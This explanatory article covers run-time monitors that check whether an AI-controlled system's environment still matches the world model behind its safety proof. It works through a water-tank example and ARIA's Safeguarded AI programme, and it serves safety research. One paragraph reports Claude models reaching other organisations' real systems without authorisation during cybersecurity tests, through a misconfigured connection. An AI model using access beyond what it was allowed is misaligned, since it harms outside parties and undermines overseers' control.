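# Run-time monitoring of AI-controlled environments against mathematical world-models

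## What a model monitor is and why a safety proof needs one

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that an automatic controller will keep a machine within safe limits. The proof is about equations that model the machine and its surroundings, so it applies to the real machine only while the real surroundings behave as the equations describe. Run-time monitoring against a world model means checking this while the machine operates. A program called the model monitor compares incoming observations with the equations and raises an alarm when the two no longer match. People can then step in, or a simpler, more trusted controller can take over.

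Some AI safety researchers want AI systems that run power grids, vehicles or supply chains to carry proofs of this kind, because testing cannot rule out a failure that no test has triggered. They acknowledge that the equations may not match the world, and the model monitor is part of their answer to that weakness.

### A tank and its safety proof

Take a tank that holds 10 litres and must never overflow. Once a second, an AI controller reads the water level from a sensor accurate to ±0.1 litre and picks a net flow between −1 and 1 litre per second. The pumps hold that flow until the next reading.

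To prove anything about this set-up one first needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the environment evolves and responds to the controller's actions. Write x for the true level, y for the sensor reading and u for the flow that the controller picks. The model has two lines:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with −1 ≤ u(t) ≤ 1

|y(t) − x(t)| ≤ 0.1

The second line allows any sensor error up to 0.1 litre at any moment, and the proof has to hold for every such error. Listing possible behaviours like this, without assigning them probabilities, is called *nondeterminism*.

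Next comes the *safety specification*, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Here it is x(t) ≤ 10 at all times.

Now suppose the controller never picks a flow larger than 9.9 − y. The true level is at most y + 0.1, so after one second it is at most y + 0.1 + 9.9 − y, which is 10. The controller can always follow this rule, because even at the highest possible reading, 10.1, it only has to drain 0.2 litres per second. The flow is constant between readings, so the level changes in a straight line and cannot rise above both its starting and ending values. A tank that starts at or below 10 litres therefore stays at or below 10 litres. The condition "level at most 10" is an *invariant* because it holds at the start, every step that the model allows preserves it, and it implies safety. A *safety certificate* is this argument written in a form that a simple program can check.

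The argument does not depend on how the controller makes its choices. The controller can be a neural network that nobody can interpret, as long as its choices obey the rule or a few lines of code correct those that don't.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same arrangement for AI systems in general. A world model describes what would happen if the AI produced a given output, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The world model is needed because harm happens outside the AI. Without one, a verifier can establish only facts about inputs and outputs, such as "the controller never picks a positive flow when the reading is above 9.9". Whether that prevents a flood depends on how the pumps and water behave.

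Dalrymple and colleagues also demand a lot of the modeller in their definition. The world model should cover all future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and where feasible it should over-approximate them, meaning it should include more possibilities than can really occur.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a sound bound on the probability of failure with a proof short enough for people to read. They say strong guarantees need level 8 or above. The tank proof is at level 10, but that rank measures the reasoning from model to conclusion, not whether the model is true. World models have a separate scale, which runs from learned black-box simulators (level 1), through models fully audited by human experts (level 3), to models formally proven to be sound abstractions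 of the laws of physics (level 4). Level 5 uses no model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. A level 5 proof would not need a model monitor, but the tank cannot have one because in some possible world someone empties a bucket into it.

### How much a wrong model costs

Suppose somebody leaves a hose running into the tank at 0.5 litre per second. The certificate is still mathematically valid, but it no longer describes this tank. If the tank contains 9 litres and the sensor reads the level exactly, the rule permits a flow of 0.9 litre per second. A controller that follows the rule can then overflow the tank within one second, because the two flows together bring the total to 10.4 litres and its capacity is 10.

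A footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues puts a number on this dependence. If a policy provably meets its specification over n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

The reasoning is short. If the model is right at every one of the n steps, the proof applies and nothing bad happens. The chance that the model is right at step one is at least 1 − ε, the chance that it is right at step two given that it was right at step one is again at least 1 − ε, and multiplying these together gives the bound. (This reads ε as a limit that holds whatever has happened so far. If it is only an average for each step taken alone, the safe figure is the slightly lower 1 − nε.)

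For n = 10,000, which for the tank is a little under three hours, the bound is about 0.99 with ε = 10^-6 but only about 0.37 with ε = 10^-4. A model that is right 99.99% of the time (ε = 10^-4) therefore supports little confidence over that period.

Longer horizons require a smaller ε. To keep the bound at 0.99 for a year of one-second steps, ε has to be about 3 × 10^-10, which testing cannot establish in practice. By a common rule of thumb, N independent trials without a failure support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of no more than about 3/N, so one would have to watch the tank for roughly 300 years without seeing it depart from the model. Even then, the figure would hold only for conditions like those of the test.

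The bound is only a lower limit, because many errors in a model are harmless. A leak in the bottom of the tank, for example, breaks the equation x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) but makes an overflow less likely. The formula also treats the whole run as failed at the first wrong step, whereas real departures from the model tend to begin at some moment and then persist. A hose that is running now will probably still be running in ten seconds. Monitoring is worthwhile because this persistence may leave time to notice a departure before the tank floods. People or a fallback controller can then respond, although the monitor does not make the model wrong any less often.

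One could instead widen the model. Let it include an unknown extra flow of up to 0.5 litre per second in either direction, tighten the controller's rule to u ≤ 9.4 − y, and the proof survives the hose. The price is half a litre of usable tank, and a hose running at 0.6 can still cause an overflow. In a system less simple than a tank, a model wide enough to include every conceivable disturbance usually leaves no action that is provably safe. So the modeller has to stop somewhere, and the monitor watches for whatever lies beyond that point. (Whether adequate world models are possible at all for very complex settings is in dispute.)

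Dalrymple and colleagues similarly want the world model, or the relevant parts of it, to be open to audit or monitoring at run time, because it sets out its designers' assumptions and those assumptions may hold only part of the time. An *assumption* here is any claim about the environment, the sensors or the actuators on which the certificate depends.

### Three things one could monitor

"Monitoring an AI system" can mean several things, and the hose example helps to separate them. Suppose the hose starts running when the tank holds 3 litres and the controller is filling it at 0.5 litres per second.

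A model monitor compares what happened with what the world model predicted. The model predicts a rise of 0.5 litre. Each of the two readings may be off by 0.1 litre, so they should differ by 0.3 to 0.7 litre. The true rise is 1 litre, so the readings differ by at least 0.8 litre. The difference between prediction and observation is the *residual*, and this one is too large to be consistent with the model. An observation that the model rules out or makes very unlikely, like this one, is an *anomaly*. The monitor raises the alarm after one second, with 6 litres of space left.

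A property monitor checks the safety requirement itself. For the tank, it might sound an alarm when the reading passes 9.9, since the true level could then exceed 10. It needs no theory of pumps or hoses, and it works whatever the cause of the problem. But it gives no warning while the tank fills from 3 litres to nearly 10, and by then it may be too late to do much.

An action check examines each flow the controller proposes before the pumps carry it out, and blocks any that break the rule. It protects well against a bad controller, but it relies on the same equations as the proof, so it offers little protection when the model is wrong. At a reading of 9.0, it will pass a flow of 0.9 even with the hose running, since 9.0 + 0.1 + 0.9 is exactly 10.

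The model monitor also misses some failures. If a software fault makes the controller ignore its rule and pump the tank past the brim, the water still behaves as the equations predict, every residual is small, and no alarm sounds. A careful designer would therefore want all three programs. The rest of the discussion concerns the model monitor because it is the only one that tests the premise the certificate depends on.

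Even a monitor for a tank involves design choices. A hose that trickles in 0.05 litres per second produces a residual within the sensor's tolerance, but it adds 3 litres in a minute. A departure that is too small to see in one step but adds up is called *drift*. Tightening the tolerance would catch drift sooner, but the sensor's ordinary error would then set off alarms. Two quantities describe this trade-off: the *false alarm rate*, which is how often the monitor raises an alarm while the model still holds, and the *detection delay*, which is the time from the start of a departure to the alarm.

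### Where the proposal comes from

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, includes the monitor in its plans. Its Safeguarded AI programme published a first thesis in February 2024. The programme's director at the time, David "davidad" Dalrymple, set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the consequences of another AI agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits, with certificates as evidence.

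*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the revised text of that thesis, mentions run-time monitoring twice. One mention is among the tasks for the human-computer interface team, who were to build tools for checking incoming data against the world model, "especially the propositions claimed about it in a safety proof". That qualification matters because a model of a power grid has a great many variables, most surprises in them have no bearing on safety, and an operator who is alerted to all of them will soon ignore the alerts.

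Dalrymple's other mention of monitoring is in the part of the plan about training controllers. He recommends monitoring the functions of the sensor inputs and state estimates used in the certificate, even for a neural network that has already been verified, to detect when the real environment diverges from the modelled one. In the same part of the plan, he calls for a backup policy that gives up performance for stronger guarantees over a wider range of situations. The thesis therefore contains one monitor that informs people and another that is close to the automatic controls, but Dalrymple does not explain how they would fit together.

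*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* followed in May 2024, with Dalrymple as one of its two lead authors. It discusses monitoring under deployment infrastructure, right after recommending *defence in depth*, the use of several layers of protection so that one failure does not cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues write that it "might be desirable" to watch for signs that the world model is inaccurate and to disable the AI system when they appear. They add that the system needs a trustworthy backup, because one cannot simply switch off the controller of a moving car. They are firmer in their worked example of an autonomous vehicle, which they say should include monitors that check the world model's assumptions about its operating conditions, and should take backup action predictively when those assumptions fail.

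They also suggest limiting how long a verified system may run before it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. This reduces n in the bound. With ε = 10^-4, cutting the run from 10,000 steps to 1,000 raises the lower bound from 0.37 to 0.90. But over ten such runs in a row, the bound falls back to 0.37 unless each new verification includes fresh evidence that the model still fits. Shorter runs therefore do not remove the need to compare the model with the world.

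A year later, in February 2025, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams for the interfaces and the software platform beneath them. The call listed run-time monitoring last among six examples of what the interfaces might do, and no longer included the phrase about propositions in the safety proof. ARIA planned to judge the interface teams by reviews from their users and decide after twelve months whether to continue. The call set no target for detection delay or false alarms, the numbers one would want for judging whether a monitor works.

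The programme then changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and that many of the capabilities the programme had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part. The remaining toolkit was to serve mathematical assurance in general, including verifying software and hardware, whereas the earlier plan had aimed at controlling physical systems. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

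Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, rewrote the thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, v2.0, Ammann reports that the £18 million once meant for machine learning has moved to tooling, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Run-time monitoring is again the last of six interface capabilities, now with the explicit purpose of "adding defense-in-depth". Elsewhere Ammann describes a possible application in which a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller are certified for their *joint* behaviour. This is more ambitious than adding a monitor after the proof, because the proof would also have to cover what happens when the main controller's model fails, which requires a second, more permissive model.

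### What exists so far

The public record shows a plan for a model monitor but no finished one. In May 2026, almost a year after interface work was due to start, Ammann still listed run-time monitoring among the capabilities the programme was "interested in seeing developed". As of late November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page reports no working monitor either.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has funded some of the parts that a monitor would need. In June 2026, its projects page listed 22 theory projects, including work at Birmingham on certificates for systems with random behaviour and at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents. None of the 22 has run-time monitoring in its title, though a title is weak evidence of what a team does. An applied team called SAILS has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models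 of the processes they described. A monitor would compare incoming data with models of this sort.

A demonstration on a physical system is now less likely. ARIA has dropped the planned second call for cyber-physical applications, though the first-phase projects will run to their end, and has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. In early December 2026, the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed an open call for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Those proofs will also depend on assumptions about the hardware that runs the software and about what an attacker can do. ARIA plans to have a red team attack each verified system, which tests the assumptions during development. A model monitor could check them once the software is in use, but ARIA does not ask for one in the call's published outline.

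## Choosing which assumptions of the safety proof to check

The two equations for the tank leave out almost everything about it, such as water evaporating, the pumps warming up and limescale collecting on the walls. Few of these omissions could cause an overflow, so the monitor's designer has to work out which ones could.

The harmless leak shows where to draw the line. It breaks the model's first equation, so a monitor that tests the equation will raise an alarm. But the proof needs only the inequality

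x(t+1) ≤ x(t) + u(t)

and the leak does not break that. The certificate still holds, so switching to the fallback controller would cost performance without making an overflow any less likely. The monitor should test the inequality.

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) applies the same idea to systems whose equations have no convenient exact solution. A safety proof for such a system usually shows that the system stays inside some region, without tracing its path. The paper's monitor also checks the region, so the real system may depart from the modelled path wherever the proof does not depend on that path.

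The alternative is a general anomaly detector, which flags any unusual input. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, object that its output often has no clear connection to the guarantee. For example, if the detector in a self-driving car flags an odd-looking stop sign, nobody can say how far that undermines a proof that the car will not collide with anything.

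Harmless departures may still be worth recording. A leak of 0.3 litres per second exactly cancels a hose adding 0.3, so the proof's inequality holds until somebody mends the leak. A log entry that a technician reads once a week seems about right.

### Reading the list off the proof

For the tank, one can go through the proof line by line and ask what each step takes for granted about the physical world.

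The claim "The true level is at most y + 0.1" assumes that the sensor never reads more than 0.1 litre low. The claim "After one second it is at most y + 0.1 + u" also assumes that the water level follows the equation, the pumps deliver no more than the controller asked for, the next command arrives on time, and nobody else adds water. The proof also needs a starting level of at most 10 litres. The rule u ≤ 9.9 − y applies to the controller, so it belongs to the action check.

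It then helps to know how far each assumption can be weakened before the proof fails. The model allows a sensor error of 0.1 litre in either direction, but the proof still holds for larger errors when the sensor reads high. The tank can overflow if the sensor reads more than 0.1 litre low. A high reading only requires the controller to drain more, and because the pumps can remove a litre per second, the controller can still obey its rule at a reading of 10.9 litres. The sensor can therefore read up to 0.9 litre high on a full tank.

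| Kind of assumption | What the tank proof needs | Can the monitor observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | The level starts at 10 litres or less | Inferred: a first reading of 9.9 or less is enough, if the sensor is sound |
| Dynamics | The level rises by no more than the net inflow | Inferred from successive readings |
| Bound on disturbance | Extra inflow is zero (or at most 0.5 litre per second in the widened model) | Inferred from successive readings |
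| Sensor error | The sensor reads at most 0.1 litre low | Not observed, with only one sensor |
| Actuator response | The pumps deliver no more than the commanded flow, and hold it steady | Inferred from readings, or observed directly with a flow meter |
| Timing | The next command takes effect within one second | Observed directly, with a clock |
| No other actors | Nobody else adds water | Not observed, though its effect on the level is |

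Of these assumptions, timing takes the least effort to check, but it is easy to forget. If the tank contains 9 litres, the flow is 0.9 and the next command comes half a second late, the total reaches 10.35 litres.

Several rows of the table share the same test. When the level rises too fast, the residual shows that an assumption about the dynamics, the pumps, the sensor or the absence of hoses is false, but not which one. This hardly matters for raising an alarm, but it matters a great deal for choosing a response, because a fallback controller that uses the same broken pumps won't help. A flow meter would distinguish a pump fault from a hose.

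Published proofs are an incomplete guide to which assumptions to check. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and run-time assurance of physical systems. They sorted the assumptions into 14 kinds, counting some under more than one.

Over half of the labels Li and colleagues assigned in their survey (53.8%) concerned modelling, such as the form of the equations or their range of validity. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. Li and colleagues suspect that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it, even where the guarantee depends on it. They cite one exception, a proof that holds only while at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing. A monitor can check this condition by counting the missing measurements. The survey left out work on scheduling,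 security and human interaction, so its low counts for timing, tampering and human behaviour are weaker evidence of neglect.

Dalrymple expects certificates typically to state that if condition A holds at one time, then the probability of condition B at a later time lies within certain bounds. Monitoring only A would miss the assumptions in the world model behind the certificate. For the tank, A would be the starting level, and every other row of the table would be in the world model.

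A neural-network controller may come with no proof that a person could read line by line, so Ruchkin and colleagues find the assumptions by search. They divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes, run the verifier on each box, and take all the boxes where it succeeds as the assumption. The result is usually too irregular to monitor directly, so they look for simpler conditions that together imply it. These conditions may fail when the proof still applies, but they never hold when it does not. The verified boxes must also cover a reasonable range, because if verification succeeded only for a sensor with no noise, the monitor would raise an alarm almost constantly.

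*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes using foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, to turn requirements and verification results into candidate monitoring rules. This might save a lot of work on a power grid. However, the candidates could omit an assumption, and testing them would not reveal the omission. Mitsch and Platzer avoid this by deriving the monitor from the formal model with a machine-checked proof, though this method covers only what someone wrote into the model.

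### What to do about assumptions nobody can observe

Only readings of the tank's level are available, so a program cannot check directly whether the true level matches the model's prediction. Mitsch and Platzer instead check whether some true level, within the permitted sensor error, would explain the readings under the model. When the controller adds 0.5 litre, for example, readings of 3.0 and 3.7 pass, since the level could have gone from 3.1 to 3.6. They treat imperfect pumps the same way, by checking whether some flow close to the commanded one would explain the readings.

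The monitor shows only that at least one possible level fits the readings, and that level may not be the real one, so the proof has to cover every level the readings allow. The tank's rule already covers them all, because it leaves room for the full 0.1 litre of error.

What one loses is sensitivity to drift. Mitsch and Platzer show that if a monitor compares only neighbouring readings, then over n steps the true value can stray from the prediction by up to

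2Δ(n + 1)

where Δ is the bound on sensor error. For the tank, Δ is 0.1, so after a minute the permitted discrepancy is 12.2 litres, which is more than the tank holds. Carrying an estimate of the level forward from one reading to the next narrows this considerably.

The monitor does not check the bound on sensor error. Mitsch and Platzer assume "non-faulty sensors" throughout and rely on sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors, to make this true. With only one sensor, a constant error cancels out when the monitor subtracts one reading from the next, so the error never appears in the residual.

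There are other substitutes, and each has its price:

- A second sensor replaces "this sensor is accurate" with "the two sensors will not go wrong in the same way at the same time". That is easier to believe, but a power surge could still falsify it.
- A wider margin makes the assumption weaker. The rule u ≤ 9.5 − y keeps the tank safe even if the sensor reads 0.5 litre low, at a cost of 0.4 litre of usable space.
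- A weekly check with a dipstick catches a faulty sensor, up to a week late.
- A locked lid makes it harder for anyone to add water, and a switch on the lid gives the monitor something to observe. Water could still come in through a pipe that nobody thought of.

Some premise about the world always remains unchecked. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), which concerns checking proofs while a system runs, acknowledges that its own method has this limit, because checking that a step is correct does not establish the environmental premises behind it. People need to argue for those premises from engineering evidence, such as a sensor's maintenance record.

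### Combining confidence in several assumptions

When a monitor has to infer whether an assumption holds, it can rarely give a definite answer. Ruchkin and colleagues instead have it output a *confidence*, an estimate of the probability that the assumption holds given the observations so far. They then combine the confidences for the separate assumptions into a single confidence for the whole guarantee.

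Each monitor first needs calibration, so that when it outputs 0.8, the assumption holds about 80% of the time. Uncalibrated monitors are often far off. Ruchkin and colleagues correct them by fitting a two-parameter curve to recorded runs in which they know whether the assumption held. If the proof needs two assumptions to hold, the simplest way to combine their monitors' calibrated outputs is to multiply them.

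Multiplying the confidences in two assumptions gives the exact probability that both hold if the confidences are accurate and the assumptions fail independently. If the assumptions tend to fail together, for example in a power cut, the product is too low, which is a cautious error. If they tend to fail at different times, the product is too high, but not by much so long as both confidences are high. With confidences of 0.9 each, the product is 0.81, and both assumptions hold at least 80% of the time whatever the dependence between them. A long list of assumptions is more of a problem, since even seven at 0.99 each give a combined confidence of only 0.93.

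Ruchkin and colleagues prove that if the combined confidence does not overstate the chance that the assumptions hold, it does not overstate the chance of safety either. This is because the safety proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold, so safety is at least as probable as the assumptions. Low confidence is a sign of danger only if the model accounts for most safe behaviour and broken assumptions usually lead to failure.

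The method was tested on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. In the first, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. One monitor estimated whether the starting position and sensor noise lay in the verified range, and the other checked whether the last six observations fitted the model. Some of the 2,002 runs used a steeper hill than the model allowed.

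The second system was an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it. One monitor estimated whether the current position and heading were in the verified range, while the other compared recent motion with the model. There were 194 runs, and a fin jammed in a third of them on average.

The table gives two measures of how well each monitor predicted safety. *Discrimination* is the chance that the monitor gives a random safe moment a higher confidence than a random unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Overconfidence* is the most by which the monitor's confidence exceeded the actual rate of safety in any of ten bands of confidence.

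| Monitor | Car: discrimination | Car: overconfidence | Vehicle: discrimination | Vehicle: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State assumption alone | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Model-fit assumption alone | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

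Every combination separated safe from unsafe moments better than either monitor alone. The product did well for such a simple method. Logistic regression and the Bayesian estimate also need recordings of both monitors running together, which rules out developing the monitors separately. The assumptions were also well chosen. When they failed, the car succeeded only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time.

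The overconfidence is more worrying. Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated the monitors to penalise it more heavily. This worked for the underwater vehicle, where the product's figure fell from 0.18 to −0.08, but the car's figure stayed at 0.18. The problem was in predictions above 90%, where an operator would feel safest. The researchers suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning rather than a final judgement on safety, which seems right. The experiments mainly introduced faults that the monitors were built to detect, so the monitors would probably perform worse on unexpected faults than these figures suggest.

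### Operational design domains

Engineers also write down conditions of use less mathematically, as an *operational design domain*, which states where and when a system may operate. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) traces the term to automated driving, where it includes weather, geography and time of day. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has adapted it for individual AI components.

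For the tank, the domain might be "indoors, lid closed, no other water supply connected". An operator can understand this at a glance, unlike a list of inequalities. But these conditions only loosely match the proof's assumptions. Opening the lid to look in takes the tank outside the domain without causing danger, and a pump can jam while every condition is met.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* notes that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, which means they cannot define a complete domain either. In practice, some monitors check broad conditions such as the state of the vehicle, while others check whether the input data fall within the range of the training data.

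One response is to learn the boundary from simulations. Torfah, Junges and colleagues did this for TaxiNet, a neural network for taxiing aircraft, in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021). In 2022, members of the group presented a general framework that treats the system as a black box, requiring no knowledge of its inner workings, and tried it on autonomous driving.

The learner must produce a monitor that predicts, from a sequence of observations available in operation, whether the system is about to leave its domain. It uses examples from a simulator to propose a monitor, tests it against the simulated system, adds the cases the monitor got wrong to the examples, and repeats the process.

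For the tank, the simulator would include a variable for whether a hose was running, but the monitor would have no access to it. The learner might arrive at a rule such as "the last three readings each rose more than expected". This also replaces a condition that nobody can observe, but it gives up the proof. The learned boundary is only as good as the simulator, which is itself a world model. If nobody put hoses into the simulator, nothing in training would lead the learner to a rule that guards against them.

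Later work has mostly varied parts of the method. Cluitmans's bachelor's thesis, *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (2025), tried a version on three driving scenarios using decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) addresses the related problem of deriving the operational conditions from data.

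The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models. Its domain covers what is permitted as well as what is physically possible. For example, a robot may be able to drive down a crowded hospital corridor but be barred from it at certain hours. Leaving the domain voids all guarantees that depend on it and triggers a move to a safe state. The design requires that the same estimate of the world always produce the same verdict, which makes audits easier but does not correct a wrong estimate.

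Four incidents that Anthropic reported in September 2026 show what can happen when nobody checks such a condition. During cybersecurity tests, the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Trying to reach an outside address before each run could have exposed the mistake.

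## Checking observations against a model of what can happen

The tank's world model lists what can happen without giving any probabilities, so a check against it has a yes-or-no answer. Either the model allows the observations or it does not. (Models with probabilities call for statistical tests instead.)

The hard part is getting the answer in time, because the model allows infinitely many behaviours. The controller may pick any permitted flow, and the next command may arrive at any moment within the second, so a monitor cannot search through every possibility while the tank fills. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016; shorter version 2014) uses mathematical proof in advance to reduce the check to some arithmetic that the system can do as it runs.

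### Turning the safety proof into a monitor

The running example in *ModelPlex* is also a water tank, at first with a perfect sensor. Mitsch and Platzer write the model as a short program. With the numbers used here, it has four steps:

1. The controller picks any flow u with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1 and u ≤ 10 − x.
2. A clock starts at zero.
3. The level changes at the rate u for at most one second and never goes below zero.
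4. The program returns to step 1, any number of times.

This program combines a computer's choices with a differential equation (step 3), and Mitsch and Platzer reason about it in a logic built for such combinations. The safety certificate is the claim that *every* run starting with 0 to 10 litres ends with 0 to 10 litres. A theorem prover checks it once, before anyone turns on the pumps. The logic can also express the claim that *some* run leads from a given old state to a given new one, which the monitor has to check each second for the latest pair of observations. If some run of the model produces the observed change, the certificate covers that change, because it covers every run.

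The claim about "some run" still contains a loop and a differential equation, so a small computer could not evaluate it quickly. The prover simplifies it offline:

- One pass through the loop is enough to explain one second, so the prover drops the loop.
- "The controller picks any flow" becomes "there is a flow u", with the limits on u as conditions.
- The differential equation has a simple solution, x + u·t after t seconds, which replaces it.
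- The monitor will know the commanded flow and the elapsed time, so these take the place of "there is a flow" and "there is a duration".

Writing x⁺ for the new level, this leaves only arithmetic:

−1 ≤ u ≤ 1 and u ≤ 10 − x

0 ≤ t ≤ 1

x⁺ = x + u·t

x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0

The prover could not settle these parts of the claim in advance because they depend on what the tank and the controller actually do. The monitor checks whether they hold, one step at a time.

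An engineer could write these lines by hand for a tank, but even here it is easy to make mistakes. Mitsch and Platzer mention two. One is to read "a clock starts at zero" as requiring t to be zero when the monitor runs. The other is to check at only one end of the step that the level is not negative. A monitor derived from a proof does not contain such mistakes.

A running hose makes the third line fail, and a late command makes the second fail. Some failures are harmless. Suppose 0.3 litre is left and the controller drains the tank at the full rate for a second. The third line predicts −0.7 litre, but the level can't fall below zero, so the check fails. Mitsch and Platzer recommend treating frequent violations as a sign that the model needs revising. Here the modeller could add that the outflow stops when the tank is empty.

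### What a passed check guarantees

Suppose the level starts between 0 and 10 litres, and every pair of consecutive observations since then has passed. The main theorem of *ModelPlex* then guarantees that the level at the latest observation is also between 0 and 10 litres. In the proof, one run of the model links the starting state to the next observation, another links that observation to the one after it, and so on. Because the model is a loop, these runs placed end to end form a single long run of the same model, which is safe because every run of the model is safe.

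The theorem also allows anything irrelevant to the model and the safety specification to change freely, so the water can get warmer without setting off the alarm.

The guarantee covers only the moments when the monitor has an observation. The level could rise above 10 litres and fall back between two readings, and the readings might still fit the model. A passed check also does not guarantee anything about later moments, since the hose may start right afterwards. A failed check shows only that the certificate no longer supports any conclusion, so the tank may or may not be overflowing.

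A check can also fail too late to help. For example, the hose could overflow a nearly full tank before the monitor has a second reading to compare. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a *prediction monitor*, which checks each command before the pumps receive it. The next level must be safe even if the real flow exceeds the modelled flow by a stated amount. If that amount is 0.5 litre per second, the condition is u ≤ 9.5 − x. This leaves half a litre of usable space unused, just as widening the model did. If departures from the model are unbounded, no monitor can guarantee safety.

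In a simulation of a smaller tank, the monitors ran a check every two seconds. An unexpected inflow of 0.05 litre per second began at 12 seconds, and the model monitor detected it at the next check, at 14 seconds. The action check alone would have missed it, because the controller had made no error.

### Allowing for sensor and pump errors

The simulated sensor was perfect. Readings from a real one would almost never satisfy the equation x⁺ = x + u·t exactly, so the alarm would sound nearly every second. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) therefore check whether some possible true levels would explain the readings.

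For the tank, this also reduces to arithmetic. Each reading may be off by 0.1 litre, so with y⁺ for the new reading, an explanation exists exactly when

|y⁺ − y − u| ≤ 0.2

If each pump may also deliver up to 0.05 litre per second more or less than the controller commanded, and only one pump runs at a time, the right-hand side becomes 0.25.

Passing the check now gives less assurance than before. Suppose the sensor reads 9.0 when the true level is 9.1. The rule u ≤ 9.9 − y permits a flow of 0.9, and a hose adds another 0.2. The total is 10.2 litres, but the tank holds only 10, so 0.2 litres spill. The tank is now full, so the sensor reads between 9.9 and 10.1, and every reading in that range passes the check despite the spill.

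The rule covers every level that the *current* reading allows, which was enough in the original proof, where the water obeyed the model. For a passed check to guarantee safety, Mitsch and Platzer require the controller to cover every level that the *next* reading will allow as well. For the tank, the rule becomes u ≤ 9.7 − y. The model then predicts a level of at most 9.8, so a reading that fits the model is at most 9.9, and no level compatible with that reading is above 10. The stricter rule leaves another 0.2 litre of space unused. A tank that follows it, starts with a reading of 9.9 or less and passes every check is safe at every check, provided the sensor stays within its stated error.

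### Catching a slow leak

Now suppose the hose leaks only 0.05 litre per second into the tank. A *pairwise check* compares each reading with the one before it. If the readings have no error, each differs from the prediction by 0.05, which is within the tolerance of 0.2, so the check never fires. With sensor errors, it might fire by chance when a reading that is nearly 0.1 too low comes just before one that is nearly 0.1 too high.

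The tolerated deviation can grow to 2Δ(n + 1) over n steps because each pairwise check starts again from all the levels around the last reading, including some that earlier readings had ruled out.

A *rolling check* remembers what earlier readings ruled out. It keeps the lowest and highest levels that are still possible, L and U. Each second it moves both by the commanded flow and then cuts off whatever the new reading excludes:

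L⁺ = max(L + u, y⁺ − 0.1)

U⁺ = min(U + u, y⁺ + 0.1)

If L⁺ is greater than U⁺, no sequence of true levels that obeys the model can explain the readings, and the monitor raises the alarm. The monitor needs to store only two numbers, however long the tank has been running.

The table shows the leak in a tank that starts at 3 litres with the pumps off. The readings are exact, but the monitor has to allow for measurement error.

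| Second | True level and reading | Levels this reading allows | Levels that fit all readings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.90 to 3.10 | 2.90 to 3.10 |
| 1 | 3.05 | 2.95 to 3.15 | 2.95 to 3.10 |
| 2 | 3.10 | 3.00 to 3.20 | 3.00 to 3.10 |
| 3 | 3.15 | 3.05 to 3.25 | 3.05 to 3.10 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 3.10 to 3.30 | 3.10 only |
| 5 | 3.25 | 3.15 to 3.35 | none, so the alarm sounds |

The alarm comes at step 5, after the hose has added 0.25 litre. Sensor errors can delay it. In the worst case, the sensor's reading starts 0.1 litre too high and drifts to 0.1 litre too low over eight seconds, which hides half of the rise. The alarm then comes at step 9, after the hose has added 0.45 litre.

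The rolling check always raises an alarm once the unexplained water exceeds 4Δ, or 0.4 litre, so no permitted sensor error can delay the alarm beyond that point. This limit does not grow with time, so the check eventually catches any steady leak. It would catch a leak of 0.001 litre per second in less than seven minutes.

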